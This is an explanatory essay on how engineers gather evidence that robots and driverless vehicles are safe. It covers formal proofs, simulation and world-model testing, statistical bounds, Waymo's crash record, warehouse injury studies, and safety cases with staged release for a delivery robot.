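Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, took one safety requirement from a written sentence to a moving robot. They used a small four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, set up for inspections in the nuclear industry. Its navigation software relies on estimates that can occasionally lead to unsafe movements, so they added a separate component that can only stop the robot. The requirement was that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. They built up the evidence in four steps:

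1. They wrote the requirement in a restricted form of English, and a tool called FRET translated it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The result was G(too_close → F stopped), where G means "always" and F means "eventually".
2. They wrote the stopping component as a program with a single rule. If something is too close, the program sends a stop command and records that the robot has stopped. A model checker, which explores every possible execution of a program, confirmed that the component satisfies the formula.
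3. Another small program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels. The researchers modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it replaces every command with zero speed once the stopping component requests a stop.
4. They ran the whole system in a simulated nuclear store, then in a laboratory with cones and barrels, some of which they moved while the robot was driving.

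In the laboratory, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. In simulation, the stopping component had to stop the robot repeatedly, even after the researchers had adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe areas. This is decent evidence that the robot needed the extra component.

The formula is weaker than the original sentence. The model checker can't handle explicit times, so "immediately" became "eventually", and a robot that hits a wall and then stops also satisfies the formula. A robot with the delivery robot's brakes and reaction time can stop within 5 cm only at 0.2 m/s or less, and it needs 86 cm from 1.5 m/s. The proof does not include speed, so it holds at both speeds.

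The proof also leaves out the sensors and the brakes. Benjumea and colleagues replaced the lidar readings with true-or-false inputs, and the stopping component records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the stop command, without measuring the wheels. The proof therefore does not show that the robot will stop if the lidar misses a pane of glass or the brakes fail. In the prototype, the stopping component also shares its lidar and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. The researchers want to separate the two in a final version.

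### Checking the model while the robot runs

The Safe-ROS component monitors the distance to obstacles. Engineers can add another monitor that checks whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold, as Mitsch and colleagues did for their stopping distances.

The delivery robot's stopping distances assume that its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second. If the control loop runs ten times a second, the robot's speed should drop by at least 0.2 m/s per pass once it is braking. On wet leaves, it might drop by only 0.1 m/s. The monitor can detect this within a pass or two, and the software can then switch to the longer stopping distances for weak brakes.

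But the robot detects the problem only when it brakes, which may be in front of a pedestrian. A designer could make it brake briefly at the start of each trip, although the leaves may be further along the route. Some assumptions are even harder to check. If every sensor misses an object, no measurement contradicts the model, so the monitor does not react.

### Choosing what to simulate

Simulation can test parts of a robot that are very hard to describe in a proof, such as a learned policy that reacts to camera images. Engineers supply a simulator, a set of scenarios and a rule for judging each run, and get a record of which runs failed.

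Testers can't simulate every scenario. If eight conditions vary at a blind corner, including a child's speed, the grip of the ground and the height of the sun, and each has ten possible values, there are 100 million combinations. About 120 well-chosen runs are enough to include every pair of values at least once. Those runs would include a fast child on wet ground, but might miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is also low. They would also leave out anything nobody had modelled, such as a dog's lead.

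Engineers can also search for failures directly, a method called falsification. The software calculates how close each run came to breaking a limit, rather than marking it as a pass or a fail, then changes the conditions to bring the next run closer. The table shows this method for the delivery robot at the blind corner. The robot is moving at 0.5 m/s and detects the child at 1.1 m.

| Child's speed | Brakes | Gap left when the robot has stopped |
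|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | Normal | 0.49 m |
| 2 m/s | Normal | 0.04 m |
| 2.5 m/s | Normal | −0.19 m |
| 2 m/s | Half strength | −0.53 m |

A negative gap means the child reaches the robot before it stops. The first two runs both pass, but the gap shrinks as the child gets faster, which a simple count of failures would not show. The search therefore tries higher child speeds and finds a failure just above 2 m/s.

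Falsification, the search for situations in which a robot fails, is good at finding design errors, but it does not estimate how often they would cause harm. For example, it might show that a robot would hit a four-year-old running at a certain speed around a particular corner, but hardly any four-year-olds may run that fast there. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed the situations that cause them.

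*RedVLA* (2026) describes a related approach for learned policies, in which researchers add hazards to a harmless scene to provoke unsafe behaviour. The two policies they tested on real robot arms completed simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl, more than 90% of the time, but this success rate did not show how the robots would behave around hazards. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

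### Estimating one-in-a-million failures

To estimate how often a robot fails, engineers can draw scenarios at random, as often as they occur in the world, and count the failures. If the true failure probability is p and they make n runs, the typical relative error is

√((1 − p) / (pn)) ≈ 1 / √(pn)

To estimate a robot's failure rate with a standard error of 10%, engineers need to see about 100 failures in simulation. If the robot fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs, and the estimate will be within 10% of the true rate only about two times in three. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes nearly 400 million runs. At ten seconds per run, 100 million runs take about 32 years on one computer simulating in real time, or 12 days on a thousand computers.

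Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. Engineers make dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), over all runs x that fail

Here p(x) is the probability of the run's conditions in the world, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation.

Suppose the robot hits a child only if a child runs out, which happens on one trip in 10,000, and the detector reacts late, which happens one time in 100. Both happen together on one trip in a million. If the engineers make each happen in half of the simulated runs, a quarter of the runs end in a collision. To correct for this, they give each collision a weight of 4 per million, so the estimated rate is a quarter of that, or 1 per million, which matches the true rate. About 300 runs are enough to estimate it to within 10%.

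The engineers can rely on so few runs only if they know what causes the failures. Suppose the robot also injures someone on five trips per million by catching a dog's lead, and the engineers have simulated leads only as often as they occur in reality. Their 300 runs will almost certainly contain no such accident, so they will estimate a risk of 1 per million, apparently to within 10%, when the true risk is 6 per million.

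Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that researchers have used importance sampling to assess a self-driving policy. They warn that the real mix of environments is hard to model and that errors in the model can bias the resulting guarantee. For example, if children run into the road twice as often as assumed, the true risk from that cause is twice the estimate.

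### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Simulated objects may have the wrong texture, lighting or friction, and learned policies can be sensitive to such differences. Badithela and colleagues correct for them by running some of the same scenarios in both the simulator and the world:

estimated real success = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

The first average comes from a large number of simulations, and the second from a small number of paired trials.

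Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further scenarios, it succeeds 44 times in simulation and 40 times on the real robot. Subtracting this difference of 8 percentage points from 90% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 82%.

The simulations help more when the paired real and simulated results agree more often. If the results differ in six of the 50 pairs, the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 68 real trials alone. If they differ in ten pairs, with the same totals, the estimate is slightly less precise than one from the 50 real trials alone. In their own experiments with robot arms, Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials, but they also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

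That is a modest saving, and the method corrects an average success rate rather than a rare failure. If the simulator misses a failure that happens once in 10,000 trips, 50 paired trials will almost certainly miss it too. The guarantee also requires the test scenarios to be a random sample of the places where the robot will work, so a sample of laboratory tables gives a guarantee only about laboratory tables.

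### Testing robots in generated video

In a conventional simulator, someone has to build a digital copy of each object. A video world model instead generates the camera images that should follow from the robot's movements. The robot's policy uses these images to choose the next movement, and the model then generates the next images.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video model in this way. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed tabletop robot on five tasks and compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the versions accurately on ordinary tasks. Its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low.

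They then edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, and recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would lower the success rate most, a new background less, and extra objects on the table least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 means that they lie exactly on a rising straight line. A simulator that predicted half of every real success rate would also have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not show that the predicted rates are right.

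For the safety tests, the researchers generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the researchers set up both scenes with props. This is a promising way to find hazards without endangering anybody, but the researchers give examples instead of a success rate, so it is unclear how many real hazards the model would miss or how many of the hazards it predicts would never happen.

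The simulated runs lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge the videos. The model was also poor at simulating contact between small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

In several newer systems, simulated results closely match real ones. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.93 for seven table-clearing policies. Its model also infers the robot's movements from the generated images, and the software ends the run if these differ too much from the movements the policy commanded. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 for six policies over 540 evaluations, though its model replayed each policy's recorded actions instead of letting the policy react to the generated images. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a simulated ranking of eight policies closely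 matched a real-world leaderboard after only 100 hours of computing on one type of Nvidia chip.

A system that predicts average success well can still predict failures poorly. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 20 tasks for two-armed robots. The best model's results had a correlation with the simulator's of 0.60 for success rates, but only 0.05 for the stage of the task at which policies failed. When the simulator runs were repeated, the correlations between the two sets were 0.94 and 0.90 on the same two measures.

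They also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. In one case, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, the models underestimated the effect in 95% of comparisons.

That is a serious weakness for safety testing, because falsification is a search for these sudden changes. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a related error, in which existing models showed robots completing grasps that actually failed. Its improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which is still far too large for estimating how often rare accidents happen.

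Results also vary widely between tests. Ctrl-World, which was in both comparisons, had a correlation of 0.87 on Tseng and colleagues' familiar table-clearing task but 0.17 in Zhang and colleagues' test. Part of the gap probably arises because Tseng and colleagues pooled easy and hard success criteria, while Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task. Even so, a manufacturer should not assume that a world model that works for one robot and task will work for another.

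None of these tests involved a robot driving among pedestrians. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), which documents a newer robotics model, describes safety tests that tracked collision rates, among other measures. But these were mostly for standing two-armed robots, and the document places the risks of mobile platforms outside the model's current scope.

### What a cylinder can show about a child

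Testers use two standard cylinders to check that driverless warehouse trucks detect people. One is 200 mm across and 600 mm long and lies across the truck's path to represent a person on the ground. The other is 70 mm across and 400 mm high and stands upright to represent a lower leg. The truck has to detect each cylinder and stop in time.

These tests are easy to repeat, and they suit a laser scanner that stops the truck for any object in its path. They are less informative about many of the people and things a delivery robot meets:

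- A small child's ankle can be thinner than the upright cylinder, and a cylinder does not run out from behind a hedge.
- A wheelchair's footrests stick out in front of the person, and its frame has narrow tubes. A scanner that looks at a single height may detect the wheels but miss the footrests.
- Both cylinders are solid and opaque, so passing reveals nothing about whether the scanner can detect a pane of glass.

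A learned detector needs different tests because it may recognise people well but ignore a cylinder, or stop for the cylinder but miss a child. The manufacturer should test it with many body shapes, clothes, postures and mobility aids moving through the robot's path at realistic speeds. Crash-test dummies are useful for measuring injury after contact, but a detector may not respond to a dummy as it would to a person.

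Physical tests of dangerous actions need harmless props. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers gave a robot arm unsafe instructions involving a baby, a power strip and a cigarette. They used a soft mannequin for the baby, disconnected the power strip from the mains and left the cigarette unlit, and a supervisor kept an emergency stop within reach. They also recorded trials in which the arm began a hazardous movement but stalled before completing it. Recording these trials is a sensible precaution because a robot that avoids causing harm only because it is clumsy may become more dangerous as its skills improve.

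### Fifty successes in fifty trials

Suppose a learned policy succeeds in all 50 of its physical trials. Its true success rate could still be well below 100%. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates which success rates are compatible with the result. When every trial succeeds, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is

0.025^(1/n)

If a policy succeeds in all 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 92.9 to 100%, so it could still fail as often as once in 14 attempts. More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, NVIDIA gives an interval of 80.5 to 95.9% after 70 trials and 88.0 to 91.8% after 1,030.

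The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the robot will face. Fifty deliveries to the same doorstep on a dry morning are weak evidence about other doorsteps in the rain. The count must include every trial. A policy with a true success rate of 95% has about an 8% chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. If engineers repeat the 50-trial test up to ten times and report only a perfect set, they have a better-than-even chance of getting one. A trial should count as a success only if the robot completed the task safely.

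Fifty trials are far too few to assess the risk of serious injury. A manufacturer would need about 3.7 million consecutive trials without a failure, all with the same software, to bring the upper end of the interval for the failure rate down to one in a million. At 100 trials a day, that would take about a century.

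## Operating statistics, safety cases and the decision to release

A fleet of 1,000 delivery robots that each make ten trips a day completes 3.7 million trips in about a year, while a test team would need a century. But a company gets those trips only by releasing the robot, so it has to base the release decision on other evidence and use the fleet's record to check that decision afterwards.

### The rule of three

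Suppose a robot has the same small probability p of a serious accident on every mile, and has driven n miles without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, because with a higher p the record would be a surprising piece of luck:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. p ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small

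Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is a little less strict than the two-sided interval used earlier for 50 successful trials, which gives about 3.7/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and include about 96 deaths. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because they produce fewer events to count. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a car would need only about 4 million miles without an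 injury to show that its injury rate was no higher.

After its robot broke the Chicago bus shelter, Coco told Popular Science that this was its first collision with "a structure like this" in more than a million miles. With one collision instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the true rate could be as high as 4.7 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each drive ten miles a day could hit up to 17 such structures a year. Coco also chose this category of collision after the accident, and gave no count of collisions with people, cars or dogs.

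### New software and new cities

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, but companies update their robots' software every few weeks or months. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The engineer Missy Cummings suggested that a faulty update might have been the cause. Waymo did not directly address that possibility, but said that every major update goes through rigorous testing and review.

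Resetting the count to zero seems too strict, since most updates change little and engineers test them first. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, suggests asking how much the miles add to the confidence the developer already had. Suppose testing makes a company 90% sure that an update leaves the injury rate at 0.1 per million miles, with a 10% chance that it raises the rate to 10. The expected rate is then about 1.1 per million, nearly all of it from the bad case. After 500,000 miles without an injury, the chance of the bad case falls below 0.1% and the expected rate drops to about 0.11. Starting from zero, the company would need 30 million miles to show a rate of 0.1.

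This works only if the 90% is an honest estimate, and it detects disasters much better than small changes. If the update had merely doubled the injury rate, half a million miles would provide almost no evidence of it.

A crash count from existing cities is also weaker evidence about a new one. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers on the kinds of streets its cars use have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. In Atlanta, its newest area, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

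### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's cars have by far the best public record of any mobile robots. They had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crash count with the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
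|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that US law requires, and human drivers' crashes from police records. It includes crashes regardless of fault and grades each by the worst injury to anyone involved. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for "any reported injury". It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the reductions it reports in those crashes may be slightly too small.

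The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

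The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49, without correcting for unreported crashes or giving extra weight to busy neighbourhoods. Waymo's full count of 0.67 is about 55% lower than even the 1.49 figure, and that comparison is rather unfair to Waymo. The difference is therefore hard to attribute entirely to the choice of method.

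Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the crashed Waymo cars were empty. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%. The reductions in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists don't depend on occupancy either.

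Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers was unfair because the cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's adjustment for neighbourhood partly corrects for this, but it can't account for time of day. Liu also wants independent researchers to have the raw data. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of crashes, but outsiders cannot rerun the cars' sensor recordings.

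Cummings objects that remote staff help the cars, and argues that a safety claim should describe their role. This hardly matters to passengers today, because the crash counts cover the whole service, including its staff. It would matter if Waymo expanded its fleet faster than its support centres. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, has found that the remote assistance follows industry practice.

There is still too little evidence to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. Zipper reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither directly Waymo's fault. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this is a worse rate than the US average of one death per 80 million miles. But at the average rate, 1.6 deaths would be expected over that distance, and two crashes are too few to establish Waymo's rate, which could be anywhere from one per 18 million miles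 to one per 520 million. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

A lower crash rate per mile can also come with an increase in miles driven. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% before crashes went up, but that threshold does not follow from its crash rates. If its injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, a Waymo car can drive about 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving it replaces before injury crashes increase. A ride that replaces a walk or a bus trip, however, probably adds some risk.

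### Pavement robots and humanoids

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Robots on pavements have no public record comparable to Waymo's. The federal reporting rule covers vehicles on public roads, not delivery robots on pavements.

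The available evidence is a handful of company statements, lawsuits and complaints. Popular Science reports that Chicago has added a category for delivery robots to its 311 complaint line. That should help the city find bad locations, but without the robots' mileage the city can't tell whether they are getting safer. Complaints may also rise simply because more people know whom to call.

Records of accidents at work have the same gap. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes a worker at a water bottling company killed by a driverless forklift, although the forklift had sensors to detect people in its path. Other warehouses can learn from such an investigation, but they cannot use it to work out how often driverless forklifts kill people.

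Humanoids have even less of an operating record, and miles would be a poor way to measure it. A humanoid could injure someone while standing at a kitchen counter, so its manufacturer should count the hours it spends near people, as well as falls and contacts per hour. For a delivery robot, the number of people it passes may be more informative than distance, since it passes more people in a mile across a crowded square than along an empty street.

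### Injuries without a collision

Even a complete count of collisions would miss some of the harm. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The sample covered more than 140 sites from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain.

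The robots took over much of the lifting and walking, but the remaining work became faster and more repetitive. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries to the pace. The increase was sharpest at busy times such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. In online posts that the team analysed, some workers described targets two or three times as high as those at ordinary sites, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025).

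The total number of injuries went up if an ordinary warehouse has more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones, because the 77% rise in non-severe injuries then outweighs the 40% fall in severe ones. Deciding whether the workers are better off also requires weighting a strained shoulder against a broken leg, just as a planner needs weights for different collisions.

OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report by a coalition of unions that found a 54% higher serious injury rate at Amazon's robotic sites than at its other sites in 2019. This appears to be the opposite of what Burtch and colleagues found, but different definitions probably explain much of the conflict. The report counts an injury as serious if the worker is moved to light duty, whereas Burtch and colleagues reserve "severe" for injuries that keep people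 off work. The report's comparison also does not adjust for other differences between the sites.

A robot that never touches anyone can still injure people through the work it leaves them to do. For example, depot staff who load 60 delivery robots an hour could get sprains. The risk assessment should include these staff, and the company should track their sprains as well as the robots' collisions.

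### Three meanings of "safe enough"

None of these statistics determines how much risk is acceptable. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes "better than a human driver" as the standard everyone agrees on for self-driving cars, but says there is no common way to prove that a car meets it. In practice, there are at least two other standards.

British safety law requires employers to make risks **as low as reasonably practicable**. They must adopt a protective measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose fitting a softer bumper to each of 1,000 robots costs $300 per robot and would prevent one serious injury, valued at $250,000. The total cost of $300,000 is slightly more than the value of preventing the injury, but not grossly disproportionate to it, so the company must fit the bumpers. The standard can therefore require improvements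 even to a robot that is already fairly safe. Its weakness is that what counts as "reasonably" practicable depends on estimates of cost and benefit, and the company usually makes the first estimate of both.

A standard of **better than an average human** would let the company leave the bumper off as long as the robot beat that average. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a delivery robot could replace people who walk as well as people who drive. Using Waymo's human benchmark, someone delivering groceries by car over a two-mile round trip would be involved in about 7.5 injury crashes per million deliveries. The robot on the side street, with its hypothetical risk of 1 per million, is much safer than that driver but probably less safe than someone who walks over with a shopping bag.

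The best argument for accepting a modest improvement is that waiting also causes harm. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) models how small risks in the short term might lead to larger gains later, as developers learn from operation. Jonathan Adkins, head of the US association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. The argument is strong on roads, where human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but much weaker on pavements, where walking couriers kill hardly anyone.

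Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead asks self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a **careful and competent human driver**. This standard is much harder to beat. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal US crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Leaving out all these crashes would roughly halve the human death rate and so double the 275 million miles. The standard is also harder to measure, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo therefore compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, using individual situations instead of crash rates.

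A delivery robot should, it seems, be at least as safe as a careful human, since pedestrians expect other people on the pavement to look where they are going. Even if the robot meets that standard, the company should still fit a bumper.

### A safety case for the delivery robot

Before release, a developer can write a safety case to show that a robot meets such a standard. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks this main claim into smaller ones and provides evidence for each.

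The main claim for the delivery robot might be that the robot is acceptably safe when delivering groceries on the mapped pavements of one district, at up to 1.5 m/s and never on ice. One of the smaller claims is that on no more than one trip in a million, the robot will hit a child at a blind corner while the robot is still moving. The argument for this smaller claim has four parts.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
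|---|---|---|
| The robot slows to 0.5 m/s at blind corners | Survey of the district, speed logs | A van parked where there was none before |
| It detects a child at 1.1 m | 300 test approaches without a miss | Children who look or move unlike the test figures |
| It stops within 17 cm | Braking tests on dry, wet and leafy ground | Worn brakes |
| Children there run at no more than 2 m/s | Video counts at several corners | A child on a scooter |

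By the rule of three, 300 approaches without a miss mean that the robot misses at most 1% of children. If a child runs out on one trip in 10,000, as in the simulation example, the risk of a missed child is at most one in a million per trip. Splitting the claim up lets the developer support this figure with a few hundred tests, whereas demonstrating it directly would take about 3 million trips.

That saving depends on assumptions that the developer must also defend, such as how often children run out and how fast they move. If a child is riding a scooter at 4 m/s, the robot has to detect them from almost 2 m away, so the third column of the table matters as much as the second. The corner is also only one hazard, and if 20 hazards each have a limit of one in a million, the limit for the whole robot is 20 in a million.

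UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, specifies what a safety case must cover but does not set a maximum accident rate or require a particular test. It lists many things the developer should consider, asks for an independent assessment, and requires measurements in service that could reveal when a claim is no longer true. For the corner, one such measurement is how often something approaches the robot at more than 2 m/s.

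Under the University of York's SACE guidance (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), developers first define and justify the robot's operating context. They then identify hazardous scenarios, decide how the robot should operate safely in them, and turn those decisions into design requirements. They must also argue separately that the robot stays safe if it leaves its operating context. A delivery robot, for example, needs this argument in case a street market sets up along its route.

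Waymo says it decides whether its cars are safe enough before each release, without relying on crash statistics to establish this. It checks the new software against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service, aiming for an "absence of unreasonable risk". Some evidence doesn't require millions of miles of driving. For example, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo then uses crash statistics to check whether the process works.

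### Staged release and withdrawal

A company can limit the harm from a mistake in its safety case by releasing the robot in stages. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and at first kept off motorways. The delivery robot might go through these stages, with made-up trip numbers:

| Stage | Restrictions | Trips without contact before the next stage | 95% upper bound on contacts |
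|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One street, 0.5 m/s, supervisor walking alongside | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 trips |
| 2 | Ten streets, 1 m/s, remote supervisor | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 trips |
| 3 | Whole district, 1.5 m/s | Monitoring continues | |

Neither of the first two stages can demonstrate a contact rate near one in a million. They can catch only gross errors, but they do so at speeds where a collision does less damage. Each stage also changes the robot's situation, so slow trips on one street are only partial evidence about faster trips on ten streets. Supervisors also prevent some contacts, so if one grabs the robot just before it hits a pram, the company should record that a contact would have happened.

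Serious injuries are too rare for the company to rely on them as a warning, so it needs to track more frequent signs of trouble, such as emergency stops and near misses, and decide in advance what will make it withdraw the robot. Suppose near misses normally average two per 10,000 trips. The company could stop the fleet if it sees six or more in any batch of 10,000. If the near-miss rate hadn't changed, this would happen by chance in about one batch in 60. If an update tripled the rate, the company would have a 55% chance of reaching the threshold in the first batch and about an 80% chance of reaching it by the second. The company should stop the fleet immediately after a serious injury, at least until engineers know whether the other robots have the same fault.

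The company should write these triggers down before release, when nobody yet has a quarterly target that could influence the choice. Outsiders can also force a withdrawal. After complaints in Chicago, Alderman Daniel La Spata temporarily banned Serve's and Coco's robots from his ward, according to Popular Science, and more than 3,600 people signed a petition for a citywide ban.

### When developers argue their own case

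The developer usually writes the safety case and wants the robot to be approved for release. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will mostly find evidence that it is. She recommends that they look for ways it could be unsafe.

In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A robot company could easily make the same mistake after a million uneventful miles.

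Without a safety case, though, the developer's assumptions would still exist but be harder for others to find. The "what would undermine it" column is a partial remedy if someone who gains nothing from the release fills it in. The company could give an independent team the robot, the test logs and a few weeks to test it, including with children's scooters, and pay the team for each hole it finds in the case. It could also publish the robot's mileage, contacts and near misses, as Waymo does for its miles and crashes, so that people who share the pavement with the robot can check whether the case still holds.
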